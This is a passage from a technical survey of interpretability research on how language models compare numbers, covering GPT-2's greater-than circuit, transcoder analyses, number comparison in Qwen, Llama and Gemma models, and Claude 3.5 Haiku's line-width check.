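2. Take the sum that determines the output scores and replace MLP 10's term with its value from the corrupted run. Layer 11 still reads the original term.
3. Recalculate D, with the original start year as the bound.

A component that normally raises the probability of years above 32 will now raise the probability of years above 01. Invalid end years such as 20 become more likely, and D falls. Ordinary activation patching would also change layer 11's input, so it couldn't separate MLP 10's direct effect from its effect through layer 11.

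The choice of corrupted prompt limits which components the search can find. Both prompts require an end year after the start year, so patching reveals only components whose output depends on the start year itself. A component that detected from the words "lasted from" that a later year should follow would behave much the same in both runs, so patching it would change almost nothing.

### The route from the start year to the answer

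Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the output, testing all 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs. The largest direct effects came from MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9, counting from 0). An MLP can't access earlier tokens, so attention heads had to bring the start year to the final position. MLP 11 relied mostly on the three MLPs before it, and MLP 10 on MLPs 8 and 9. MLP 9 relied on MLP 8 and head 9.1, and MLP 8 on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

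A poster by Hanna and colleagues adds an eighth head, 6.1, to these seven, as does *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024). The latter is one of several studies that use the task to test programs that search for circuits automatically.

The researchers used the logit lens to see what each component contributes. This method multiplies a component's output by the matrix that normally turns the final residual stream into token scores. The heads attend to the start year, and their outputs give that year's token a higher score than any other token in the vocabulary. They appear to copy this lower bound to the final position without comparing it with anything. The pattern that separates valid from invalid years first appears in the MLPs.

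The table shows how much performance dropped when the researchers patched each MLP's direct path to the output, and when they patched its paths through later MLPs.

| Layer | Drop, direct path | Drop, through later MLPs | Pattern in the logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% | A diagonal that follows the start year, with no greater-than pattern |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% | Raises the years after the start year |
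| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% | Raises the years after the start year |
| MLP 11 | Not reported | None possible | Raises roughly the first 50 years after the start year |

MLP 8 mostly prepares information for the later layers, and MLPs 9 to 11 together perform the comparison. MLP 11 also seems to limit how long the event can last.

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues fed the normal prompt through the circuit's paths and the 01 prompt through everything else. D was 72.7 per cent, about 89 per cent of the full model's score, and the cutoff was slightly sharper than before. When they swapped the two prompts, D fell to −36.6 per cent, worse than the average of about −2 per cent for a uniform guess over all hundred years. The model was probably treating 01 as the start year and favouring the next few decades, which are too early for most of the real start years.

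This version of the circuit begins at the attention heads in layers 5 to 9. Tracing the start year back to the input tokens added MLPs 0 to 3 and three heads in layer 0, which process the year at its own position before the later heads copy it. The extended circuit kept 98.3 per cent of the smaller circuit's score. But in that test the later heads' queries, which help determine where they attend, still came from the normal prompt, so the circuit doesn't fully explain how those heads come to attend to the start year.

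### How the neurons add up

Patching most of MLP 10's neurons individually has almost no effect on the answer. No single neuron computes greater-than, for a simple reason. A neuron's direct contribution to the score of end year y is

a(s) × w(y),

where the activation a depends on the start year and the output weights w are fixed. A different start year can make the neuron's pattern over end years stronger or weaker, but can't move the point at which the pattern changes. The correct cutoff moves with every start year.

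Several neurons together can move the cutoff as the start year changes. For example, nine neurons could have thresholds at 10, 20 and so on up to 90. Each neuron switches on if the start year is at or above its threshold, and then takes one point off the score of every end year up to and including that threshold. For a start year of 32, the neurons at 10, 20 and 30 are on. End year 08 loses three points, 25 loses one, and 33 loses none. The invalid end years 31 and 32 also lose none, because no neuron has a threshold at 31 or 32. With a neuron for every year from 00 to 99, the cutoff would be exact.

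GPT-2's neurons are less regular than this. Of the ten with the largest effects in MLP 10, the fourth raises the logits of later end years whatever the start year. The third has no effect for start years from about 10 to 50, and the tenth lowers the logits of all end years when the start year falls in roughly the last decade of the century. Together, the ten produce a rough greater-than pattern, and the top 100 or 200 produce a much sharper one, with a consistent rise between the start year and the year after it. Patching the top ten as a group has the same effect as adding up their separate contributions, so the logit lens sums fairly represent these neurons' direct effects on the output.

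This design suits a task whose answers are a fixed list of tokens. It would transfer less easily to the price task, where the model must compare the bound with another number in the prompt and output Yes or No. A model could still use threshold neurons there, but each one would need to respond to both numbers.

### The ordering of the years

When Hanna and colleagues used PCA to plot the MLPs' input activations in two dimensions, the points ran clockwise in order of start year. The outputs of head 7.10, which is in the circuit, were also in order, but those of head 7.8, which is outside it, were not. GPT-2's token embeddings already have part of this order, although 02 to 09 sit apart from the other years.

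GPT-2 may compare years by using their positions along this curve, but the researchers say their experiments "struggle to prove this causally". Removing the dimensions that PCA found made little difference to performance. When they removed the start year from the heads' output with LEACE, a method that erases the information a linear probe could use to predict a chosen quantity, D fell only from 81.7 to 64.7 per cent.

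GPT-2 may therefore not need the ordering. The heads' output identifies the start year as a token, and the MLPs could use that to look up which years they have learned come later. The erasure may also have been incomplete. If it treated the start year as a single number, it removed only the directions that rise or fall with the year on average. Any curvature in how the years are encoded would remain, and the MLPs could still use it. Testing this would require erasing the difference between every pair of start years, not just the overall trend.

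### Prompts that call for "less than"

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on other prompts with two-digit answers. For the prompts on which GPT-2 favoured later numbers, whether or not that was correct, they corrupted everything in the model outside the year-span circuit and measured how much of the model's behaviour remained.

| Prompt | Valid answers | What GPT-2 favours | Share kept by the circuit |
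|---|---|---|---|
| The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
| The price of that watch ranges from $17YY to $17 | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | YY itself | Circuit not involved |
| The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
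| The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| 1799, 1753, 1733, 1701, 16YY, 16 | Below YY | Years on both sides of YY | Circuit not involved |

The price prompt shows that the circuit isn't specific to dates. It is also the closest of these prompts to the interval task, although GPT-2 has to complete a range rather than check whether a number falls inside one. For the rising sequence, GPT-2 also uses MLP 7 and two more heads, and adding them to the circuit raised the share from 67.8 to 90.3 per cent.

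On the two sentences that call for an earlier year, GPT-2 uses the same circuit and makes the wrong comparison. Corrupting parts of the circuit with 01 inputs even improved its answers, as expected, because a component that makes the years just after 01 more likely will usually make years below YY more likely. On the falling sequence, GPT-2 uses other heads and MLPs but doesn't favour smaller numbers, so this isn't a working upper-bound check either.

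GPT-2 therefore has no known upper-bound counterpart to this circuit. Testing three prompts can't rule one out, because some other wording might activate it. But if GPT-2 had a general mechanism for "less than", it would probably appear when a sentence gives an end year and the model has to predict the start year.

GPT-2 seems to favor larger numbers almost by default. When the researchers gave it short sequences of random four-digit numbers, where any continuation was reasonable, it mostly continued with a larger number, again using the greater-than circuit. This tendency weakened as the sequences grew longer and had disappeared by 20 numbers. It is not known why the circuit switches on in the wrong places, and the 01 prompts can't be used to find out because they leave the wording of the sentence unchanged. One could instead patch between "started in 1732 and ended in" and "ended in 1732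 and started in", though GPT-2 may process the two so similarly that patching would reveal little.

Hanna and colleagues conclude that the mechanism lies between memorisation and general mathematical ability. Unlike a list of memorised sentences, it works in several contexts. But it may use a lookup table internally, and its failures with "less than" are evidence against a general ability to compare numbers.

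### Transcoder features in MLP 10

A description that needs a hundred or more neurons is hard to follow, and later researchers have looked for a shorter one. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, replaced MLP 10 with a transcoder, a wider network trained to imitate the layer while keeping most of its own units, called features, inactive. For an input x, the feature activations are

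z = ReLU(Wx + b),

and the output is Vz + c, where W, V, b and c are learned. The training loss is the squared error between this output and the real MLP's, plus a penalty on the size of z. A transcoder's features therefore describe a computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder's describe a state.

Transcoders also make it easier to separate what depends on the prompt from what doesn't. One feature's direct effect on a later feature at the same position is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a fixed number, the dot product of the vector the earlier feature writes and the vector the later one reads. Researchers can calculate that number from the weights alone. They can trace connections through an attention head the same way if they take the head's attention as given.

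Dunefsky and colleagues used this method on 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". The MLP 10 features that varied most received their input through head 9.1 from layer 0 features that respond to two-digit numbers. The same link appears in the weights, without any prompt. Only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers, so the link to them is unlikely to be chance. This result supports the route that Hanna and colleagues found by patching.

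The features resemble the imaginary threshold neurons more than GPT-2's real neurons do. Each of the top three responds to start years in a certain range, raising the model's scores for later years and lowering them for earlier ones.

To test whether features give a shorter description than neurons, Dunefsky and colleagues ranked each by how much their activations varied across the prompts, kept the top k of each and set the others to zero. With fewer than 24 units, the features performed better than the neurons. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply, and removing only that feature restored it. They suggest the feature hurt performance because it raises all the years about equally. That can't be the whole explanation, since raising every score by the same amount leaves the relative probabilities of the years unchanged.

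The comparison may also put neurons at a disadvantage. Ranking neurons by variation can place a very active neuron above one that has more influence on the answer. Hanna and colleagues ranked them by their effect instead. A transcoder with all its features set to zero still adds its constant c, which can supply much of the layer's usual output, whereas zeroing the neurons removes their average contribution. The transcoder also never matched the original layer's full performance. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise", and if that is true of MLP 10, the two descriptions are more alike than this test suggests.

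### Features chosen from a single prompt

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, gives a messier picture of the same task. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on GPT-2 small. Each of the transcoder's features reads the input to one MLP and helps predict the output of that MLP and all later ones. The researchers traced which features influenced the answer to a single prompt, with a start year of 1711, then looked at how those features behaved for other start years.

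Some of the most influential features hardly depend on the start year. One in layer 8 raises end years above 12, especially those above 60, whatever the prompt. It would raise 62 even for a start year of 1790. Others are active only for a narrow range of start years. One, active for start years from 06 to 14, raises end years from about 10 to 30 and lowers later ones. Another contributes only when the start year is 11, so it looks more like an entry in a lookup table than part of a general comparison.

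This is partly due to how the researchers chose the features. With a start year of 11, a feature that always favours later years helps give a valid answer, so it ranks highly even though it makes no comparison. Goodfire acknowledges that combining results from many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. The narrow features are easier to reconcile with the earlier studies, because a set of them with different ranges could cover the century much as the threshold neurons do.

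One influential feature seems to work in the opposite direction from those that favour later years. It is active only when the last two digits of the start year are below 27, and it makes end years in that same low range more likely and the rest less likely. This may help to keep the event short, but it isn't the missing upper-bound check, because it doesn't use the particular start year as its cutoff. For a war that began in 1711, this feature would make 1790 less likely as an end year, and the features that favour later years can make 1705 less likely. Together they would produce the peak in probability that GPT-2 shows after the start year.

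Goodfire also found features that have no obvious connection to order. One makes even end years more likely after odd start years, and in ordinary text it responds to the "and" in "pros and cons". Another makes multiples of five more likely. Such features can influence which valid year GPT-2 chooses, but they would barely affect Hanna and colleagues' probability difference, which adds up the probabilities of all the valid years.

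The role of each feature is also uncertain. The feature that in these prompts contributes only when the start year is 11 is active before many small numbers in ordinary text. The researchers suggest that measuring each feature's effect on the output in isolation may miss how features work together. They don't report switching features off to see whether the answers change, so the study is better evidence of what the features represent than of which ones GPT-2 needs.

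### Directions inside the attention heads

The third re-analysis, *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025), examines the inside of the heads that carry the start year. It splits each head and MLP in GPT-2 small into perpendicular directions using singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of one-direction maps. It then trains a mask that gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, aiming to match the full model's output probabilities while keeping few directions.

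For the year-span task, the mask removed about 95 per cent of the directions and kept the output probabilities fairly close to the original ones. But the reduced model gave the same answer as the full model only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent on the name-completion task. These mismatches could matter less than the 33 per cent figure suggests, since many end years are valid and a small change in the probabilities can change which one ranks first. Ahmad and colleagues do not report the reduced model's accuracy or probability difference, so it is unclear how often its different answers were still valid.

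Head 9.1 has several directions that each pick out the start year. One gives the start year the highest attention score of any token in every prompt, and another does so in 99.8 per cent of prompts. Head 6.9 has one dominant direction that always picks out the start year, and some weaker ones. These results support the earlier finding that both heads retrieve the start year, and show that head 9.1 does so in several overlapping ways.

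Ahmad and colleagues' analysis adds little about the comparison itself. They describe head 6.9 as discriminating between numbers, but the directions they analysed in the year task determine only which tokens a head attends to, and the prompt contains just one complete year. A direction can also pick out the start year without being needed. One direction in head 9.1 gives the start year the top score in 91 per cent of prompts, yet the mask reduced that direction's weight almost to zero. A pronoun task was the only one in which they changed the model's answers by intervening on individual directions. The same test on the year task would remove the strongest directions from head 9.1 one at a time and check whether the cutoff after the start year becomes less sharp.

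## Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models

Unlike the GPT-2 task, an interval check requires a model to compare numbers that are all in the prompt. Two studies from 2026 examine how newer models do this for one-sided comparisons. One follows the steps inside a single Qwen model, and the other compares six models from three families. A third study, of if-then rules, includes a rule with a two-sided range but tests only one of its boundaries.

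### Finding the larger of two numbers

In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct prompts such as "The maximum of 99 and 61 is", each preceded by one worked example. The model got all 8,010 ordered pairs of different two-digit numbers right. Qwen gives each digit its own token. For the patching experiments, the researchers used only pairs with different first digits, so the first token of the answer shows which number the model chose.

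Suppose the base prompt has 12 and 61, and the source prompt has 99 and 61. When the researchers copy the relevant part of the first number's state from source to base, Qwen answers 12. The patch transfers the information that the first number is larger, but not the number's value. Qwen apparently computes which position holds the maximum, then outputs the number there.

This makes the test stricter than the one on the price task. A patch that does nothing leaves the answer at 61, and a patch that copies the source's answer gives 99. Both score zero here, whereas on the price task either could score about 0.65.

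### A direction for each number

In layer 13, the activations at the last digit of the first number lie along a curve as the number varies, but DAS found a single direction, u, along which they increase with the number. Copying only the component along u changed the answer as predicted in 94 per cent of 400 test pairs.

Head 14 in layer 14 then carries this information to the second number's position. The head attends to the first number regardless of that number's value, and its output encodes the number along a new direction, v₁. The second number is already encoded there along its own direction, v₂, which the researchers found with PCA. The table shows the IIA for each patch, scored on the first digit of the answer.

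| What the patch copies | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|
| Direction u, at the first number | 0.940 | Not tested |
| Whole layer 13 state, at the first number | 0.072 | Not tested |
| v₁, in the output of head 14 | 0.460 | 0.000 |
| v₂, at the second number | 0.000 | 0.790 |
| v₁ and v₂, separately | 0.675 | 0.885 |
| The plane containing v₁ and v₂ | 0.810 | 0.948 |
| Whole state after layer 14, at the second number | 0.825 | 0.985 |
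| Comparison direction after layer 15, at the second number | 1.000 | 0.655 |

The first two rows raise doubts about u, because copying this one direction works far better than copying the whole state that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz's result on adding up effects suggests that the rest of the state has an opposing effect. Hindupur and colleagues treat whole-state patches as a reference, not an upper limit, but don't explain this gap. Training u again from a different starting point does support it, giving almost the same direction (cosine similarity 0.99) and the same score. The plane doesn't raise the same doubts, because it scores slightly below the whole state in both columns.

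Copying the direction v₁ inside head 14's output scores 0.460, but copying it in the residual stream just after the attention step scores 0.710, so other heads in that layer probably contribute too.

The comparison may also begin before layer 14. A direction trained with DAS at the site of v₂ partly encoded which number was larger, which is why the researchers used PCA for v₂. But any such early comparison can't be enough to decide the answer, because copying the whole layer 13 state at the second number never changed the answer as predicted when only the first number differed.

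### Adding the numbers together

After head 14 has written its output, the residual stream at the second number contains the sum

v₁f₁(y₁) + v₂f₂(y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the two numbers and f₁ and f₂ are functions that rise with them, not necessarily in equal steps. The two directions are almost perpendicular (their cosine similarity is −0.08), so the sum keeps the numbers apart. Each pair becomes a point on a plane, with one number as its horizontal coordinate and the other as its vertical coordinate. A straight line separates the pairs in which the first number is larger from those in which the second is.

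To test whether Qwen uses this plane, the researchers set its two coordinates to the average values for 15, 25 and so on up to 95. The model's choice between the two numbers changed predictably as the point moved, and its probabilities changed most directly when the point moved across the dividing line. The plane has only two of the residual stream's 3,584 dimensions.

Storing x and L this way would be convenient for the price task, since one weighted sum would give the margin x − L. A third direction could hold U. But nobody has looked for these directions in a model doing an interval check.

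The evidence that Qwen builds the plane by simple addition is stronger for the second number than for the first. If the parts simply add, patching v₁ and v₂ separately should score the same as patching the plane. The two scores are 0.885 and 0.948 when the second number differs, but 0.675 and 0.810 when the first does. The other heads that write along v₁ could account for part of this gap.

### Neurons that work within a limited range

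Qwen's MLP neurons compare the two numbers in stages, although one linear readout could find the larger from their positions on the plane. In layer 14, some neurons respond only when one of the numbers is in a certain range, and others compare the two numbers only within a limited region of the plane. Some neurons in layer 15 combine these local results and work over the whole range. Their activations are positive when the second number is larger and negative when the first is. Several of them write to the comparison direction in the last row of the table.

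A neuron that responds only when y₁ is in a certain range is itself a small interval detector. Qwen's gated neurons are well suited to this job because they can multiply. Take a simplified neuron with the activation

ReLU(y − 40) × (60 − y).

The neuron ReLU(y − 40) × (60 − y) gives 0 for 30, 100 for 50 and −300 for 70, so it is positive only between 40 and 60. Adding a second neuron, ReLU(y − 60) × (y − 40), cancels the negative values above 60, so the sum is zero everywhere outside the interval. This is the product algorithm from the first section, with one factor passed through a ReLU.

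Because its bounds are fixed, such a neuron can't do the price task on its own. Another kind comes closer, which Hindupur and colleagues describe as responding when the two numbers are within a certain distance of each other (|y₁ − y₂| < η). This is a midpoint test in which the midpoint, y₂, comes from the prompt and the half-width, η, comes from the weights. A full interval check would also need to take the half-width from the prompt.

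Llama models also have detectors with fixed ranges, which help with arithmetic. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes a neuron in layer 23 of Llama 3 8B that responds to results from 900 to 999. These are also the three-digit numbers that begin with 9, so the neuron can be seen as an interval detector or a digit detector. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that three Llama-3 models share a set of arithmetic neurons across equations, word problems and Python code. These neurons tend to keep the same role in all three formats, and responding to a range is one of the roles the researchers looked for. A model could therefore reuse such detectors in a price check, although neither study tested that.

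### Freezing twelve neurons

To find out which neurons use the plane, Hindupur and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 37,888 neurons in the MLPs of layers 14 and 15. They ranked the neurons once for changes to the first number and once for changes to the second. Twelve neurons were in the top 20 of both rankings, six from each layer.

They then patched the plane as before, but held these twelve neurons at their values from the unpatched base prompt. If the patch works through the neurons, freezing them should block its effect. IIA fell significantly, so a large part of the effect passes through these neurons. For an interval check, one could similarly patch the stored value of L or U and freeze the neurons thought to compare the number with that bound.

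Freezing the neurons shows which route the patch takes, but not whether Qwen needs that route. The researchers say they show only sufficiency, because the model may solve the task another way if these neurons are missing. They also chose the neurons using the same kind of patch as in the freezing test, so the drop is little evidence about neurons that matter only on ordinary prompts.

The final comparison direction doesn't fully account for the comparison either. The researchers trained it on pairs in which the first number differs, and it scores 1.000 on those but only 0.655 on pairs in which the second number differs. A direction that represented only "the first number is larger" should work about equally well on both, so Qwen may keep some of the result elsewhere in the layer 15 state.

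### Three numbers in a row

When the prompt has three numbers, Qwen seems to store a flag at the second and third numbers for whether each is the largest so far. At the third number's position, heads 14 and 18 in layer 14 bring in the first two numbers, and neurons in layers 14 and 15 again do local comparisons and combine them. In layer 20, a head at the end of the prompt attends to the position of the maximum and writes that position into the final token's state.

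IIA was too low to be useful, so Hindupur and colleagues measured how far each patch moved the relative scores of two candidate answers. By that measure, the flags and the stored position all affected the output. Changing the second number had little effect through the third number's position, which suggests that the model completes that comparison earlier. It is still unknown how the final head determines where to attend, but the researchers suggest that the model may check the flags from last to first and stop at the first one that is on.

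The price task also has three numbers in a row, but flags like these would check only the upper bound. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55, the flag at 8.55 is always on, and the flag at the price is on only if the price is above 8.55. Prices of 3.50 and 0.90 therefore produce the same flags, although 3.50 is inside the range and 0.90 is below it. To separate them, the model would need another comparison, such as a flag for the smallest number so far.

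### "Is 1923 > 1987?" in six models

The evidence in this report so far comes from one model. In *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) gave the yes-or-no question "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" to four Qwen models, a Llama and a Gemma. They made a second prompt by swapping the two numbers, so the right answer is Yes for one prompt and No for the other. They then patched the models by copying states from the Yes prompt into the No prompt, and measured how far this moved the difference between the two answers' scores. A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means the patch fully restored the Yes prompt's score difference.

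In every model, patching at the start of either number had a noticeable effect. This is expected because the first digits of two random four-digit numbers differ about eight times out of nine, and when they differ, they determine the answer. The test is less precise in Llama 3 because the first token of 1923 is "192", so a patch there replaces three digits at once.

At the end of the prompt, the patch first took effect through the attention heads of a middle or later layer. The table lists the two heads with the largest effects in each model, numbered by layer and then head.

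| Model | Accuracy | Strongest head | Effect | Second head | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 99.8% | 17.1 | 0.32 | 17.11 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8% | 24.5 | 0.37 | 24.7 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.7% | 22.5 | 0.33 | 23.0 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.7% | 18.15 | 0.22 | 20.1 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 98.1% | 15.4 | 0.23 | 13.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 99.8% | 25.8 | 0.08 | 38.14 | 0.07 |

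(For Qwen2.5-7B, the paper's main text names head 5 of layer 18, but its ranking of heads and its figures give head 15.)

In Qwen2.5-3B, the same two heads ranked highest for numbers with two, four and eight digits. The effect of head 24.5 grew from 0.27 for two digits to 0.37 for four and 0.47 for eight. The strongest heads in all four Qwen models are between 61 and 67 per cent of the way through the layers.

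### Paths and steering

Bhardia and colleagues next used path patching to find which heads feed into the strongest heads. In Qwen2.5-3B, head 20.12 had the largest effect on both 24.5 (0.15) and 24.7 (0.10). Qwen3-1.7B had a stronger chain, in which head 13.11 affected 15.9 (0.40), and 15.9 affected 17.1 (0.25) and 17.11 (0.15).

In Qwen2.5-3B, head 24.5 contributed most to a neuron that raises the score of "Yes", and head 24.7 to one that raises the score of "No". The researchers see this as two branches, one for each answer, and say all the Qwen models share this structure. But with only two possible answers, both branches could be responding to the same result with opposite signs.

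The evidence for this claim is much weaker in the other two Qwen models. No listed path in Qwen2.5-7B has an effect above 0.07, and none in Qwen3-4B reaches 0.02. The paths listed for Qwen3-4B also run through head 22.6, although head 22.5 stood out in the earlier test. So only two of the four models have a clear sending head that feeds the strongest heads.

For the steering test, the researchers took the direction along which a head's outputs vary most and added different amounts of it to the head's output. In Qwen2.5-3B, the gap between the log-probabilities of Yes and No shifted roughly in proportion to the amount, and the answer often flipped. The head's influence on the decision is therefore graded, not all-or-nothing. The test doesn't show that the head makes the comparison, because steering a head that only passes on the result would have the same effect.

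### How different are the model families?

Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen models use a few identifiable heads, while Llama and Gemma spread the comparison over many components. This fits Gemma, where the strongest head has an effect of only 0.08 and several others have effects nearly as large. It fits Llama less well, because Llama's computation is more concentrated than Qwen2.5-7B's when measured by the ratio of the strongest head's effect to the second strongest's (2.6 versus 1.7).

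PCA plots are the other evidence for a difference. In the Qwen models, the Yes and No prompts are not clearly separated in the residual stream just before the layer with the strongest head, but they are after it. In Llama, they are already separated at layer 13, two layers before the strongest head. In Gemma, they begin to separate around layer 18, well before layer 25.

These plots show only the two directions in which the activations vary most. A comparison result could be present in a direction with less variance, which the plots omit but a trained probe would detect. The layer at which the separation appears may therefore depend as much on how strongly each model represents the result as on when it computes it. Training the same probe at every layer of all six models would be a fairer test of when each model computes the result.

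The families may also differ in how they represent single numbers. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) used numbers in ordinary web text to measure how much each attention head's query weights rearrange the distances between numbers of different orders of magnitude. The most extreme head scored 0.72 in Qwen3-4B, compared with 0.21 and 0.29 in two Gemma-2 models. However, the rearrangement in Qwen did not preserve numerical order, so it probably isn't a step in comparing numbers.

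In the Gemma models, Bassi and Tomar found sparse autoencoder features that respond selectively to some magnitudes, but none whose response rises or falls steadily with magnitude. These features look a little like Qwen's range-selective neurons, but their responses were erratic, and the researchers tested what a probe could decode rather than the models' answers.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) finds number comparison in two attention heads in GPT-2 small, but in five heads and an MLP component in Pythia-160M. Hanna and colleagues, using a different method, found a different circuit in GPT-2 small, in which MLPs make the comparison. Some of the apparent differences between model families may therefore also come from the methods used to study them.

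### Two accounts of Qwen2.5-7B

Both main studies include Qwen2.5-7B, and their accounts seem at first to conflict. Hindupur and colleagues find that neurons at the second number's position have compared the numbers by layer 15. Bhardia and colleagues find that a greater-than signal appears at the final token in layer 18, through head 15. They argue that this head helps create the signal, because the residual stream entering layer 18 doesn't yet separate the Yes and No prompts.

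But an attention head also reads from earlier positions. If the result were already stored at the second number, a head that only moved it to the final token would produce the same plots, with no separation at the final token before layer 18 and clear separation afterwards. The layer order allows this, since the comparison would be finished three layers before the head moved the result. Qwen also does something similar in the three-number task, where a head in layer 20 collects the result at the end of the prompt.

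The idea that head 18.15 moves a finished answer is an inference, and neither study established it. One study asked for the maximum of two-digit numbers, while the other asked a yes-or-no question about four-digit numbers. One study used the instruction-tuned model, while the other lists the model without the "Instruct" label. The path-patching results don't settle the question either. The strongest listed path into head 18.15 comes from a head in layer 0, but those tests only traced paths between heads, so they could have missed a result written by neurons in layer 15.

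A direct test would use the yes-or-no prompt and patch the comparison direction at the second number after layer 15. If head 18.15 moves the answer, the patch should change Yes to No, and freezing the head's output should block much of that change. Some of the effect might remain, because other heads in layers 18 to 20 also matter.

### Rules with a stated threshold

There is direct evidence that another model makes a comparison at the number's position and then moves the result to a later position. Thavarasa and Sukumar (2026), in *Test, then Route*, studied prompts with rules such as "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat", followed by eight examples and a new number. Such a rule checks the number against a lower bound stated in the prompt.

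They also used a swapped rule to separate the result of the check from the answer word. Under this rule, a number above 5 gives "cat" and any other number gives "dog". Suppose the base prompt has the normal rule and the number 7, so the answer is "dog". The table shows what should happen when the final token's state is copied into this prompt from each of three sources.

| Source prompt | Source's answer | Prediction if the state holds the check's result | Prediction if it holds the answer word |
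|---|---|---|---|
| Normal rule, 3 | cat | cat | cat |
| Swapped rule, 7 | cat | dog | cat |
| Swapped rule, 3 | dog | cat | dog |

In Gemma-3-4B, the answers in layers 20 to 22 matched the third column almost every time, and from layer 23 they matched the last one. When Thavarasa and Sukumar patched the digit's position instead, the effect was strongest in layers 14 and 15 and had disappeared by layer 20. The model apparently checks the number at the digit's position, moves the result to the final token, and then chooses the word, which is the same order inferred above for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-8B also hold the condition before the answer word, but the researchers reported the test at the digit's position only for Gemma-3-4B.

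The state in layers 20 to 22 could still contain the number rather than the result of the check, because the source prompts that fail the check also contain a different number. The researchers consider this unlikely but say that patching between prompts with different thresholds would settle it. For example, the number 5 passes a check for "greater than 3" and fails one for "greater than 7". Copying the state from the first prompt into the second should change the answer only if the state contains the result.

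They also found that a DAS subspace for the choice of word, which had an IIA of 1.00 on "dog" and "cat", worked at most 1.3 per cent of the time on "fox" and "owl". This is an example of the problem with learned swaps discussed earlier. Alpaca's boundary-check alignment held up much better when the answer words changed.

One of the rules uses an interval, with one word for numbers from 2 to 4, another for numbers of at least 5 and a third for 0 and 1. Numbers below and above the interval therefore have different answers, as in the three-reply prompt suggested earlier for the price task. Gemma-3-4B got 91 per cent of these prompts right, and the effect of patching layers 18 to 22 again depended on the number's group, not the answer word.

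However, the patches moved only between the top and middle groups, so they tested only the upper boundary of the interval. A more informative pair would have 7 in the base prompt and 1 in the source. Copying only the result of the "at least 5" check should produce the word for the middle group, since 7 still passes the "at least 2" check. That word isn't the correct answer to either prompt, so getting it would be good evidence that the model keeps the two checks separate.

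## How Claude 3.5 Haiku checks a line-length limit

GPT-2 and Qwen work from numbers written in the prompt. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continues a document whose lines all wrap at the same width, it has to check the current line's length against that width, and the text states neither number. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Haiku, traced how the model does this. Their evidence comes from a model released to the public and covers only an upper-bound check.

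### The check in numbers

Let i be the number of characters on the line so far, k the line width, and j the number of characters the next word would add, including the space before it and any punctuation after it. The word fits if i + j ≤ k, or equivalently, if j is no larger than the remaining space, r = k − i.

In the study's main example, the text wraps at 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, leaving r = 8. The next word, "aluminum.", needs 10 characters including the space before it, which would bring the line to 52, so the model should predict a newline. If the element were number 50, the next word would be "tin.", which needs 5 and fits.

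The model has to infer the width of 50 from earlier lines. Each line break gives a lower and an upper bound on the width, because the line fitted and the next word did not. The two lines before this one have 49 and 47 characters. Adding the next word, "the", to the 49-character line would have made 53, so these lines are consistent with any width from 49 to 52. At 52, "aluminum." would just fit. This ambiguity may be one reason why Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79 rather than closer to 1, though the next word is also uncertain.

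Gurnee and colleagues tested Haiku on prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it predicted newlines in the right places with high probability at every width.

### Counting characters

Tokens vary in length, so Haiku can't get the character count by counting tokens. The token embeddings contain information about length, and attention heads in the first two layers use it to compute the character count.

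Head 1 in layer 0, for example, attends to the previous newline for about the first four tokens of a line, and its output favours character counts between 5 and 20. Later in the line, it attends to recent tokens instead, and its default estimate is about 40 characters, or roughly eight tokens of five characters each. If the recent tokens are short, the head favours counts of 10 to 35, and if they are long, it favours counts above 40. Other heads do the same with different starting points. Together, five heads in layer 0 predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97.

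After layer 1, the count is still an estimate. Probes for it are typically off by five characters, which is too much for the aluminum example, where the word is only two characters too long to fit. The next layers make the count more precise.

### Why a curve is useful

Haiku represents the count as a twisting curve in about six dimensions. Ten features cover the counts from 1 to 150, each active over its own range, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65. The ranges overlap and get wider as the count rises.

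Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons for the curve, one of which is that it keeps the counts distinct without making some activation vectors far longer than others. Transformers handle large differences in length badly, and a straight line would need them to keep 150 counts far enough apart. On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still be easy to tell apart.

The other reason is that a model can compare two curved codes by rotating one of them. Suppose, as a simplification, that the count i sits on a circle at angle ωi and the width k at angle ωk. An attention head's query and key weights can rotate one code relative to the other, which gives an attention score of

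cos(ω(k − i − d)).

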